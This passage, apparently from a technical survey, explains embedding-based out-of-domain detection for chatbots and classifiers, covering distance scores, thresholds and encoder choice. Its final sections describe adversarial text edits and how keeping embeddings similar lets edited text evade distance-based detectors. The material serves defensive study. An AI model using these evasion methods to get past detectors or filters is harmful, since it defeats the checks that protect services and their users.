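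Depth alone can miss outliers that lie between clusters. A point midway between two equal clusters has about half the reference texts on each side in almost every direction, so its depth is close to the maximum of 0.5. Colombo and colleagues therefore compute a separate depth for each class and use the depth for the class the classifier predicts. If the classifier picks the wrong class for an ordinary text, the text may look like an outlier.

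### Distance from neighbours

Nearest-neighbour distance handles clusters of any shape because it uses no mean. The score is

*r*ₖ(*z*) = the distance from *z* to its *k*-th closest reference text

Nearest-neighbor distance needs no labels and assumes only that unfamiliar texts lie farther from the reference texts than ordinary ones do. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that this assumption often fails for inputs from a closely related domain, and that extreme examples in the reference set worsen the problem. If one spam message is in the reference set by mistake, a detector that checks only the nearest neighbor (*k* = 1) will accept every message that resembles it.

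A larger *k* protects against such strays but gives rare legitimate requests higher scores. In the earlier example, the bank has only two reference texts about closing a dead relative's account. A new message on the subject might be at distances of 0.3 and 0.4 from them and 1.1 from the next closest text. Its score is 0.4 with *k* = 2 and 1.1 with *k* = 3.

Nearest-neighbour distance also applies the same scale everywhere, although some topics have more varied wording than others. The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing the density of texts around *z* with the density around its neighbours. For a neighbour *o*, the calculation uses

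reach(*z*, *o*) = max( *r*ₖ(*o*), ‖*z* − *o*‖ )

The maximum stops very small distances from dominating. The local density of *z* is 1 divided by its average reach to its *k* neighbours, and the outlier factor is

LOF(*z*) = (average density of the *k* neighbours) / (density of *z*)

A value near 1 means that the region around *z* is about as dense as the regions around its neighbours. Suppose card-blocking requests typically lie 0.1 from their neighbours, and complaints lie 0.4 from theirs. A new text 0.4 from its neighbours has the same nearest-neighbour distance in either group, but its factor differs. Among the card requests, the neighbours have a density of 1/0.1 = 10 and the new text has a density of 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the factor is 4. Among the complaints, both densities are 2.5, so the factor is 1.

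The program has to find the neighbours of every reference text in advance, which for 5,000 texts means comparing about 12.5 million pairs. If the reference set contains many copies of "hello", their average reach is zero and their density is infinite. A strange text can also score close to 1 if its neighbours are a few outliers that are just as spread out. The correction doesn't always help. In *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2022), the local outlier factor had a lower average AUROC than Mahalanobis distance on the same fine-tuned model.

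### A boundary around the reference set

A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary that encloses most of the reference texts. With the usual Gaussian kernel, its outlier score is

score(*z*) = ρ − Σᵢ *w*ᵢ exp(−γ ‖*z* − *x*ᵢ‖²)

A new text *z* is scored by a weighted sum of its similarities to the reference texts *x*ᵢ, where similarity falls with distance. If the score is below a cut-off ρ, *z* is outside the boundary. Training sets ρ and the weights *w*ᵢ. Most weights end up at zero, and the texts with positive weights are called support vectors. The developer chooses a parameter ν, which is the maximum share of reference texts outside the boundary and the minimum share that are support vectors. With ν = 0.05 and 5,000 reference texts, at most 250 are outside and at least 250 are support vectors.

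The method needs no labels, but the result depends heavily on γ. Suppose a new ordinary text has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its closest reference text, which means a squared distance of 0.4 for vectors of length 1. With γ = 1, the exponential is 0.67. With γ = 50, it is about two billionths, so only near-copies of a reference text count as close to it, and the detector flags most new messages. With γ = 0.01, even a vector pointing in the opposite direction gets 0.96, and the boundary cannot follow separate clusters. If γ is too large, too many held-out ordinary texts fall outside the boundary, but detecting a γ that is too small requires examples of the texts to be caught. In typical implementations, training time grows at least with the square of the number of reference texts.

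The scores differ in how much they store and compute. These are approximate figures for 5,000 reference texts, 768 dimensions and 77 classes:

| Score | Numbers stored | Multiplications per new text |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance to the centroid | 768 | 768 |
| Mahalanobis, one mean per class | 354,000 | 354,000 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 3.84 million | 3.84 million |
| Local outlier factor | 3.85 million | 3.84 million |
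| One-class support vector machine, 250 support vectors | 192,000 | 192,000 |

All of these measures take far less computation than running a 100-million-parameter encoder on the message, so their computing time matters mainly when the reference set grows to millions of texts. A detector can also combine several measurements of a text's neighbourhood, as Ganguly and colleagues' T3 detector does.

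### Setting a threshold

Raw scores have no natural threshold. In a 768-dimensional Gaussian distribution, most points have a Mahalanobis distance close to √768, or 27.7, which would be extremely rare in two dimensions. Real embeddings are not exactly Gaussian, so a developer cannot rely on a textbook formula to set the threshold.

A developer can instead compare a new score with the scores of ordinary texts kept out of the reference set. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, turn this comparison into a p-value based on ranks. When higher scores mean less ordinary texts, the formula for 999 held-out texts is

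*p* = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as large as the new one) / 1000

If 19 held-out scores are at least as large as the new one, *p* is 20/1000, or 0.02. A detector that flags every text with a *p* of 0.02 or less has a false-alarm rate of at most 2%. If the new text is ordinary, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores, so it has a 2% chance of ranking in the top 20. This holds for any score, whatever the shape of the embedding space.

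*ConfHit* (2026) gives two conditions for a p-value of this kind. First, the score must be fitted without the held-out texts. If they were also in the reference set, their nearest-neighbour distance would be 0, and almost every new message would look extreme by comparison. Second, the held-out texts and the new ordinary text must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Messages from last spring and messages sent after a product launch are not exchangeable, and the false-alarm rate can rise without warning when customers start asking about something new.

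The 2% is an average over all the held-out sets a developer might draw. Bates and colleagues warn that the true rate for one particular set can be higher. With continuous scores, it usually lies between about 1.2% and 3% for 999 held-out texts, and between roughly 0.2% and 5.5% for 99. Bates and colleagues also construct p-values whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of held-out sets, such as 95%, but using these stricter p-values can mean catching fewer outliers.

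The false-positive rate is also an average over ordinary texts. If 5% of customers write in a dialect, and the detector flags 30% of their messages but about 0.5% of everyone else's, the overall rate is still about 2%.

A valid p-value does not measure how many attacks the detector catches. Random scores would also have a 2% false-alarm rate, but would catch only 2% of attacks. The p-value is also not the probability that a text is ordinary. In the earlier example with 10,000 texts and 100 attacks, two thirds of the flagged texts were ordinary, even though the false-alarm rate was 2%.

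To limit the average share of false flags to a chosen level *q*, a developer can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of *m* texts from smallest to largest, finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th p-value is at most *qi*/*m*, and flags the first *i* texts. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit holds even though all the p-values depend on the same held-out scores. Other procedures fail under the same conditions, including Fisher's test, which combines p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers. At its usual setting, Fisher's test should raise a false alarm 5% of the time, but the rate approaches 20.5% in large samples with three times as many new texts as held-out ones.

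The procedure needs many held-out texts when attacks are rare. With 999 of them, the smallest possible *p* is 0.001, so for 10,000 messages and a *q* of 10%, the procedure flags either at least 100 messages or none. It also needs the whole batch at once, whereas a chatbot has to decide on each message as it arrives. *A Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Ma, Zou and Liu, proposes a version for texts that arrive one at a time.

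Some developers accept a much higher false-alarm rate. Darrin and colleagues set their threshold so that at least 80% of in-domain texts pass, arguing that even carefully chosen datasets can contain many outliers.

### The objection that distance answers the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that distance-based detectors have a basic fault that no choice of score or threshold can fix. These detectors check whether an input's features are far from those seen before, but the developer wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution, and one can be true without the other.

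By Bayes' rule, the probability that a text *x* is out of domain depends on the ratio

*p*(*x* | out of domain) / *p*(*x* | in domain)

A detector trained only on ordinary texts can estimate the density of ordinary data, which is the ratio's denominator, but has no information about the density of out-of-domain data, which is the numerator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ordinary data centred on 0 and out-of-domain data centred on 2, both Gaussian with a variance of 1. A distance score rates −2 as more suspicious than 1.5 because it is farther from 0. But the ratio, exp(2*x* − 2), is about 2.7 at 1.5 and 0.0025 at −2, so −2 is almost certainly ordinary. Ranking values by distance gives an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for the ratio. A more accurate model of the ordinary data would not close this gap, because the distance score already uses the correct centre and spread.

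Li and colleagues divide the errors of feature-based detectors into two main kinds. One occurs when the encoder gives ordinary and unfamiliar inputs the same features. For example, they trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The classifier had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537.

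In the other case, the features contain the difference, but irrelevant directions obscure it. Li and colleagues used examples of the unfamiliar images to choose how many principal components to keep, which raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. The components that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images worked worse for others, so a developer cannot choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input the system will receive.

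These feature experiments used images, but Balachandran found a similar gap with text. In one test, Balachandran trained RoBERTa to classify newsgroup posts but left out the group on Apple hardware. Detectors trained only on ordinary posts had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.60 on the missing group. A linear classifier that was also trained on labelled posts from that group reached 0.88. Its inputs were measurements of how RoBERTa's output changed when Balachandran disabled parts of the network.

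The objection applies most strongly to encoders trained only to separate the in-domain classes. A general sentence encoder has learned to distinguish medicine from banking before it sees the bank's messages. The conference version of the paper, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, has a narrower title that refers only to supervised classifiers. In the longer version, the researchers concede that extensive pretraining generally improves detection.

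Barkley and colleagues found that a stronger language model can improve the detection of unfamiliar text by Mahalanobis distance, but does not always do so. They averaged the token vectors of models that had not been fine-tuned on the task, and fitted a single Gaussian to the averages without class labels. On CLINC150, AUROC rose from 0.791 with BERT to 0.903 with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. But on a test of distinguishing film reviews from other collections of text, BERT scored 0.965 and Qwen3 scored 0.951. Li and colleagues also found that even a very large image model, pretrained on internet-scale data, left some unfamiliar images indistinguishable from familiar ones.

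If out-of-domain texts were spread evenly over the embedding space, their density, the missing numerator, would be constant, and the texts least probable under the in-domain distribution would be the most likely to be out of domain. For Gaussian data, ranking texts by that probability is the same as ranking them by Mahalanobis distance. A distance score is therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who doesn't know where unfamiliar texts will fall, such as those from customers who have opened the wrong chatbot. This choice is much harder to justify against an attacker, who can reword a text until its score drops below the threshold. Attacks then gather in the regions where ordinary texts are most common.

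## Which embeddings suit out-of-domain detection

A distance score works only if the encoder gives unfamiliar texts vectors that differ from those of ordinary texts. Developers choose among three kinds of encoder. A plain pretrained model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, is trained mainly to predict masked words. A general sentence encoder, such as Sentence-BERT, is trained further to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. A fine-tuned model is trained further on the system's own task, such as sorting a bank's messages by intent.

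Suppose one customer writes "card gone, pls block it" and another writes "I would like to report the theft of my debit card". A plain model may place the messages far apart because their styles differ. A sentence encoder should place them closer together because they mean nearly the same thing, and an intent classifier should give them almost identical embeddings because they share a label.

| Encoder | Differences that tend to stay large | Differences that tend to shrink |
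|---|---|---|
| Plain pretrained model | Source, style, length, grammar | Fine differences in meaning |
| General sentence encoder | Topic and meaning | Different wordings of the same meaning |
| Model fine-tuned on the task | Differences between the task's labels | Anything that doesn't help to choose a label |

The table gives tendencies, and the best encoder depends on how the unfamiliar texts differ from the reference set.

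### New intents from a familiar source

In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) tested detectors on CLINC150, ROSTD and SNIPS, three datasets of requests to assistants. They fine-tuned each model to classify the supported intents, then scored every query by the Mahalanobis distance from its embedding to the mean embedding of the closest intent. On CLINC150, RoBERTa reached an AUROC of 0.984 and wrongly flagged 6.8% of supported queries when it caught 95% of unsupported ones. When the same model's classification confidence was used as the score, the AUROC was 0.971 and the share of supported queries wrongly flagged was 11.6%.

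The positions of the embeddings help explain this result. After fine-tuning, supported queries had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the mean of their intent, and the means of different intents were roughly at right angles to each other. Supported queries therefore lay close to the 150 intent means, which span at most 150 directions of the embedding space, and hardly varied in the remaining directions. Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, so an unsupported query that deviates even slightly in one of these low-variance directions gets a high score. Euclidean distance does not adjust for variance and did much worse.

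Podolskiy and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning is crucial. Their evidence was a set of heatmaps in which unsupported queries stood out clearly with fine-tuned RoBERTa but not with the plain version. They did not support this comparison with an AUROC for the plain model.

Fine-tuning didn't solve the hardest cases, in which an out-of-domain request resembles a supported one. CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector also accepted "read my friend's text message" as in-domain, although the assistant could not do this. On SNIPS, the false-alarm rate averaged 12.3%, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points. It varied this much because performance fell sharply whenever a withheld intent resembled one that remained.

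Owen, Ahmed and Kumar (2023), in *BED*, compared starting points for fine-tuning. They work at Yellow.ai, a company that sells chatbots, and added its own collection of insurance messages to the three public ones. They trained classifiers on features from BERT, the Universal Sentence Encoder and all-mpnet-base-v2, the compact library model. They also trained the library model with a cosine loss, which pulls messages with the same intent together and pushes others apart. These are the AUROCs for detectors that use Euclidean distance:

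| Encoder and training | CLINC150 | SNIPS | Insurance messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, classifier | 0.898 | 0.915 | 0.625 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder, classifier | 0.956 | 0.939 | 0.767 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2, classifier | 0.968 | 0.965 | 0.804 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2, cosine loss | 0.986 | 0.952 | 0.791 |

Both sentence encoders beat BERT on all three collections, so earlier training on sentence similarity probably helps, although the models also differ in other ways. The cosine loss improved results on CLINC150 and slightly hurt them on the other two. According to the paper's abstract, detectors trained this way win on every dataset, but the paper also lists exceptions on SNIPS and the insurance messages. Owen and colleagues also tried GloVe, but only with a score based on language models, so its AUROC of 0.918 on CLINC150 doesn't show how well GloVe embeddings would do with a distance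 score.

The insurance results suggest that public benchmarks can make out-of-domain detection look easier than it is. When detectors caught 95% of the unsupported insurance messages, even the best one wrongly flagged 62% of the supported ones, compared with under 5% for the best detector on CLINC150.

### Detection without labels

Many systems have plenty of ordinary text but no labels for it. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021) asked which layer of a pretrained model a detector should use for such text. BERT's top layer worked best for film reviews from SST-2, with four other datasets as the unfamiliar text, but its bottom layer was best for CLINC150, with an AUROC of only 0.646. A developer without examples of the unfamiliar text therefore cannot know which layer to pick.

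Their solution uses all 12 layers. It computes the mean and covariance of the reference texts' vectors in each layer, then measures a new text's squared Mahalanobis distance from each mean. A one-class support vector machine learns how to weight the 12 distances. With plain RoBERTa, this raised the AUROC on CLINC150 from 0.599 with the best single layer to 0.786. Replacing Mahalanobis with Euclidean distance lowered it to 0.569, so most of the gain came from accounting for the vectors' spread in each direction rather than from using more layers.

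Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model without intent labels. They continued the masked-word training on the in-domain text and also trained the model to tell in-domain text from random sentences in books and Wikipedia. Together, the two methods raised the AUROC to 0.844.

The CLINC150 results from several studies show how much the labels help:

| Detector | Uses intent labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
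| Plain RoBERTa, all layers (Xu and colleagues) | No | 0.786 |
| The same after label-free fine-tuning | No | 0.844 |
| Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, single Gaussian (Barkley and colleagues) | No | 0.903 |
| Bag of words, classifier confidence (Podolskiy and colleagues) | Yes | 0.915 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance (Podolskiy and colleagues) | Yes | 0.984 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 with cosine loss, Mahalanobis distance (Owen and colleagues) | Yes | 0.988 |

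Different teams ran these tests, so small gaps between their results mean little. But a classifier that only counts words did at least as well with labels as a 4-billion-parameter model did without them. Labels show which differences between queries matter to the assistant, which unlabelled text doesn't show directly.

A detector using only one BERT layer wrongly accepted the out-of-domain query "can you tell me how to solve simple algebraic equations with one variable". Many supported queries also begin with "can you tell me how to". A detector using all layers rejected that query but wrongly accepted "what oil is best for chicken", perhaps because the assistant handles requests for chicken recipes.

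### When the source changes

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion to Podolskiy and colleagues. They compared plain RoBERTa with versions fine-tuned in several ways, and found the plain model nearly perfect at detecting text from another dataset. These are some of the AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance, with ordinary classifier training as the fine-tuning method:

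| In-domain text | Unfamiliar text | Plain RoBERTa | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (online discussions) | RTE (inference) | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | SST-2 (short film reviews) | 0.996 | 0.893 |
| News headlines, some classes | The same collection, other classes | 0.550 | 0.877 |

The plain model outperforms the fine-tuned one when the source changes (first two rows), but does little better than guessing when only the classes change (third row). Nearest-neighbour distance raised the plain model's AUROC on the headlines to 0.816, but also raised the fine-tuned model's to 0.925.

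The two studies largely agree when they test the same kind of change. Podolskiy and colleagues mostly tested whether detectors could find new intents within one collection, while Uppaal and colleagues mostly tested whether they could tell whole collections apart. Results reported under the same dataset name can come from either kind of test. Plain RoBERTa scored 1.000 "on CLINC150" in the 2023 study, but that test used newsgroup posts as the ordinary text and all of CLINC150 as the unfamiliar text. Xu and colleagues found the same difference using a single method, which scored 0.998 when separating film reviews from other datasets and 0.786 when detecting CLINC150's own unsupported queries.

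Uppaal and colleagues explain the pattern by how the vectors cluster. RoBERTa without fine-tuning puts each dataset in its own region, so a text from another dataset lies outside the in-domain region. Fine-tuning splits that region into one cluster per label and pushes the clusters apart. Because the model now sorts texts by label, it places a text from another dataset between the clusters it most resembles, closer to the in-domain texts than before. As fine-tuning continued, classification accuracy rose but detection got worse, so the researchers suggest stopping early as a compromise.

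A developer who expects both kinds of unfamiliar text could instead use two encoders, a plain one to catch text from other sources and the fine-tuned classifier to catch new intents. This requires running a second network on each message, and it adds false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 2% of ordinary messages, together they flag between 2% and 4%.

The plain encoder is unnecessary if the classifier already labels text from the new source correctly.

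### Averaging over tokens and layers

A fine-tuned model still contains much of the general information that its final vector lacks. The usual vector for detection is that of the first token in the last layer, the one the classifier reads. Chen and colleagues instead averaged the vectors of all tokens in all layers of the same fine-tuned RoBERTa, which requires no further training. They measured FAR95, an error rate at a 95% true positive rate, for four in-domain datasets against texts from other tasks:

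| Vector from fine-tuned RoBERTa | Average FAR95 |
|---|---|
| First token, last layer | 17.42% |
| All tokens, last layer | 14.82% |
| First token, all layers | 13.26% |
| All tokens, all layers | 3.12% |

Each kind of averaging improved detection slightly, and combining them improved it much more, but nearly all the improvement was on text from a different source. With SST-2 as the ordinary text and IMDB as the unfamiliar text, AUROC rose from 0.699 to 0.976. It rose only from 0.976 to 0.979 for new intents in CLINC150, and from 0.834 to 0.838 for new classes of news headline.

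A second experiment suggests why. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict properties of a sentence from each kind of vector. Accuracy at predicting the sentence's length range rose from 49% with the usual vector to 91% with the full average, by far the largest gain among the ten properties tested. IMDB reviews are about 24 times as long as SST-2 sentences, so a vector that encodes length makes those two datasets easy to separate. Length helps much less in recognising a new intent, because supported and unsupported queries have similar lengths.

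### Sentence-BERT with and without fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues also tested a RoBERTa version of Sentence-BERT trained on natural language inference data. The table gives its FAR95 for each in-domain dataset, again using texts from other tasks as the out-of-domain examples. TREC-10 is a collection of questions sorted by type.

| Version | SST-2 | IMDB | TREC-10 | 20 Newsgroups | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
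| Sentence-BERT as it comes | 21.02% | 2.40% | 19.03% | 3.63% | 11.52% |
| Fine-tuned on the in-domain task | 35.02% | 5.65% | 0.78% | 12.13% | 13.40% |
| Fine-tuned, all tokens and layers | 9.70% | 0.33% | 0.11% | 1.67% | 3.03% |

Without fine-tuning, Sentence-BERT did better than the usual vector from fine-tuned RoBERTa, which averaged 17.42%. Fine-tuning Sentence-BERT made it worse on three datasets and much better on TREC-10, so the effect depends strongly on the task, which the average doesn't show. When Chen and colleagues averaged over all tokens and layers, starting from Sentence-BERT or plain RoBERTa gave almost the same result (3.03% and 3.12%). These tests all involve a change of dataset, so they don't measure how well an untuned sentence encoder would recognise a banking request that a bank's assistant cannot handle.

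In Reimers and Gurevych's test on arguments, Sentence-BERT did much worse on a topic missing from its training data, which is a reason for caution. The large model's correlation with human ratings fell from 75.93 to 53.10, almost as much as the base model's, so using a larger model did not solve the problem. Reimers and Gurevych suggest that cross-encoders lost less because they can compare two unfamiliar arguments word by word, while Sentence-BERT has to map each argument to the right point in the embedding space separately. They also suggest that learning to do this takes more than two training topics.

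This result suggests that the encoder is least reliable when placing unfamiliar texts, which is what a detector depends on. But the test measures how well the model ranks pairs of arguments within the new topic. An encoder could confuse arguments about the death penalty with each other and still place them all far from arguments about gun control, and a detector with gun-control texts as its reference set would then work well. Library encoders such as all-mpnet-base-v2 have also trained on over a billion pairs, so fewer topics are new to them. The risk is greater for specialised subjects and for new topics close to those in the reference set, where a small error can place an unfamiliar text among in-domain ones.

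### What an average hides

Averaging improved detection in these tests, but it can also hide an unusual passage. Suppose a text has 200 tokens and somebody replaces five of them. If those five token vectors each move by a distance *D* and the other 195 stay put, the average moves by at most

5*D*/200 = 0.025*D*

The average moves less if the five vectors move in different directions. This estimate is rough because attention moves the other 195 vectors too. A small movement can still trigger a detector that uses Mahalanobis distance. For example, if *D* is 10, the average moves by up to 0.25, which is five standard deviations in a direction where ordinary averages have a standard deviation of 0.05.

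Texts with completely different tokens can also have the same average embedding. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each text has two tokens. Ordinary texts have one token vector near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The average is about (0, 0) for both, so no score computed from it can separate them.

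Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the average with a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens. It starts from the fact that squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum of squared differences along a set of directions *w*ⱼ:

*D*² = Σⱼ (*w*ⱼ · *z̄* − *w*ⱼ · μ)²

Here *z̄* is the average token vector of the text and μ is the mean for the reference set. For each direction *w*, AP-OOD gives token *s*, with vector *z*ₛ, the weight

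*a*ₛ = exp(β *z*ₛ · *w*) / Σₜ exp(β *z*ₜ · *w*)

Tokens that point along *w* therefore count for more, and the constant β controls how much more. If β is 0, all tokens count equally. If there are also as many directions as the vectors have entries, the method reduces to ordinary Mahalanobis distance. AP-OOD computes the reference value for each direction by applying the same weighting to all the tokens of the reference set together.

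In the two-token example with *w* = (1, 1) and β = 1, an ordinary text's products with *w* are 2 and −2, so the weights are 0.982 and 0.018 and the weighted average of the products is 1.93. The reference set gives the same value, so the distance is 0. In an unfamiliar text, both products are 0, so the weighted average is 0 and the squared distance is 1.93², or about 3.7.

Training learns the directions from ordinary texts alone and leaves the encoder unchanged. It minimises the average squared distance of those texts minus Σⱼ log ‖*w*ⱼ‖². Without the second term, training could shrink every *w*ⱼ to zero, which would give every text a distance of 0. A developer who has some examples of unfamiliar text can also train on them, and Hofmann and colleagues found that more examples gave better detection.

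They tested the method on two text generators. One summarises BBC articles from the XSUM collection, with articles from other publishers, Reddit posts and chat dialogues as unfamiliar text. The other translates English into French after training on the WMT15 collection, with unfamiliar text that includes legal, medical and religious documents. Their FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar texts that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ordinary ones. These are averages over the unfamiliar sets:

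| Detector | XSUM, input tokens | WMT15, input tokens | WMT15, output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance of the average | 39.69% | 80.49% | 84.28% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 60.56% | 80.27% | 81.10% |
| Deep SVDD | 27.84% | 83.12% | 85.74% |
| Perplexity | – | – | 77.08% |
| AP-OOD | 4.67% | 75.25% | 70.37% |

On XSUM, AP-OOD cut the error of the best earlier method from 27.84% to 4.67%. Most of the gain came from news articles by other publishers, which are the closest to the reference set. The error on CNN and Daily Mail articles fell from 74.20% to 12.88%. Chat dialogues left little room for improvement, because ordinary Mahalanobis distance already missed only 0.17% of them.

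The headline improvement on WMT15, from 77.08% to 70.37%, compares AP-OOD with perplexity, which is based on the probability the model assigns to its own translation. Perplexity uses no embedding distance, so this comparison does not measure the effect of replacing the average. Mahalanobis distance, at 84.28%, is the fairer comparison, but AP-OOD learns its directions as well as its weights, so even that difference cannot be attributed to the weights alone. The best detector still accepted 70% of the unfamiliar texts, so the way it combined the tokens was not the only obstacle.

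Hofmann and colleagues report that AP-OOD is slower than Mahalanobis distance but much faster than running the encoder. AP-OOD needs every token's vector, so it cannot work with a service that returns only one embedding per text.

### Choosing an encoder and a score

Baran and colleagues compared eight out-of-domain scores on the same encoder, a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on news headlines. Nearest-neighbour distance had the highest AUROC on both headlines about new topics and tweets, exceeding classifier confidence by 0.06 on the headlines and 0.18 on the tweets. It also had the highest AUROC on nonsense texts made of random words from the familiar news categories, but that was only 0.676.

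In tests by Owen and colleagues, the encoder and the scoring method mattered about equally. On CLINC150, a classifier built on BERT had an AUROC of 0.809 with its confidence as the score. Replacing only the score with nearest-neighbour distance raised this to 0.898, and replacing only the encoder with all-mpnet-base-v2 raised it to 0.905. Making both changes raised it to 0.968.

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TAD-Bench*, varied both choices on a larger scale, pairing eight encoders with eight scores on six datasets of spam, false news and offensive language. Their "anomalies" were the unwanted texts, which they thinned out to between 3% and 5% of each dataset. The detectors had no clean reference set and had to find the anomalies within the mixed collection. The best pairs were:

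| Dataset | Best encoder | Best score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | COPOD | 0.964 |
| COVID-19 false news | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Nearest neighbour | 0.954 |
| SMS spam | OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | ECOD | 0.882 |
| LIAR2 (political claims) | OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | Nearest neighbour | 0.792 |
| Hate speech | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Nearest neighbour | 0.642 |
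| OLID (offensive tweets) | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Nearest neighbour | 0.559 |

An OpenAI encoder came first on every dataset, but on email spam the small all-MiniLM-L6-v2 reached 0.963, almost matching the top score. The largest of the three OpenAI encoders, text-embedding-3-large, came first on only two datasets. The comparison predates Qwen3-Embedding and other recent encoders.

With default settings, nearest-neighbour scores were the most reliable across datasets. But on the two spam collections, COPOD and ECOD did best. These scores measure how extreme each entry of the vector is among all the texts. Nearest-neighbour scores may have done worse there because the reference set was mixed. Cao and colleagues found that spam messages formed compact clusters, so a spam message's nearest neighbours may be other spam messages, giving it a low outlier score. A developer who builds a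 reference set from unchecked messages faces the same problem if one attacker has sent many similar texts.

The type of anomaly mattered more than the choice of encoder or score. A drug advert full of misspellings lay at the edge of the email embeddings, where most detectors could find it, but the tweet "#metoo are all racist!" lay among ordinary tweets. Across all pairs of encoder and score, AUROC on the two offensive-language datasets rarely passed 0.6. OLID contained only 21 offensive tweets, so its AUROC has a standard error of about 0.07, and even its best result is consistent with guessing.

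## Text edited to mislead a classifier

A reviewer might edit a complaint to make a classifier label it as praise. Word-substitution attacks replace a few words with near-synonyms, while character-level attacks misspell words by adding, dropping, swapping or replacing letters. Other attacks reword whole phrases, for instance by translating the text into another language and back.

*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations* (Liu, Dras and Zhang, 2022) illustrates each kind of edit with a film review about two misfits who are "magnificent" together. A BERT-based classifier labelled the original review positive and all three edited versions negative. A word-substitution attack changed "magnificent" to "opulent" and "a chance" to "a opportunities", a character-level attack changed "magnificent" to "mgnificent", and back-translation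 changed the description of the misfits to "beautiful".

### The two conditions of success

An attack succeeds if the target classifier changes its answer and a reader does not. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, express this in a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

*F*(*x*) = *y* ≠ *F*(*x*′), and *C*ᵢ(*x*, *x*′) = 1 for every *i*

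*F* is the target classifier, *x* the original text, *y* its correct label and *x*′ the edited text. Each *C*ᵢ is an automatic check that equals 1 if the two texts count as indistinguishable in some respect, such as meaning. These checks replace a human reader because an attack program tries far too many edits for a person to judge each one. On IMDB, TextFooler, a widely used attack, queried the classifier an average of 558 times per review.

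The formula does not include the correct label of *x*′. An edit that passes the checks but turns a complaint into real praise therefore counts as a success, even though the classifier's new answer is correct.

### Similarity as a condition of the attack

A common check compares the sentence embeddings of the original and edited texts and accepts the edit only if they are similar enough. Yoo and colleagues built a benchmark from four word-substitution attacks, three of which use the Universal Sentence Encoder in this way. The last three columns give the share of texts on which each attack fooled a BERT classifier:

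| Attack | Source of replacement words | Minimum similarity | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Word vectors adjusted for synonyms | 0.84 | 99% | 81% | 96% |
| PWWS | WordNet | none | 97% | 57% | 87% |
| BAE | BERT's guesses for a masked word | 0.94 | 64% | 14% | 61% |
| TF-adjusted | Same as TextFooler | 0.98 | 11% | 5% | 5% |

TextAttack, the software library that Yoo and colleagues used to create the edits, can also use Sentence-BERT to check that the edited text stays similar to the original, with a default minimum cosine similarity of 0.7. An attacker can therefore use the same encoder that an embedding detector uses.

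An attacker who keeps the edited text's embedding close to the original's can mislead a classifier without moving the text far from ordinary text. Suppose the attacker and the detector use the same encoder, whose vectors have length 1, and the attacker requires a cosine of at least 0.98 between the original and edited embeddings. The edited text then lies at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2 from the original. By the triangle inequality, its distance from any reference text can differ from the original's by at most 0.2. If the original review was 0.6 from its closest reference text, the edited review is at most 0.8 from that text. If the edit moves the embedding at right angles to the line between the original and the reference text, the new distance is √(0.6² + 0.2²), or about 0.63. Ordinary reviews probably vary in their distance from the closest reference text by more than this increase of 0.03,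 so a threshold low enough to catch the edit would also flag many honest reviews.

The geometry gives good reason to expect a weak signal when the similarity check is strict and the attacker and detector use the same encoder, but it doesn't establish how weak the signal is in practice. At TextAttack's default threshold of 0.7, an edit can move the embedding by up to 0.77, which could make the outlier score much higher. Mahalanobis distance can also magnify a small movement in a low-variance direction. If the encoders differ, an edit that moves the embedding only slightly under the attacker's encoder may move it further under the detector's.

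### Whether accepted edits keep the meaning

Two sentences can have a high similarity score but different meanings, since many encoders place a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. Herel (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, found that many existing attacks often fail to preserve the meaning of the text. Herel attributes this to the similarity check based on the Universal Sentence Encoder, and proposes replacing it with an encoder built from classifiers trained on labelled text.

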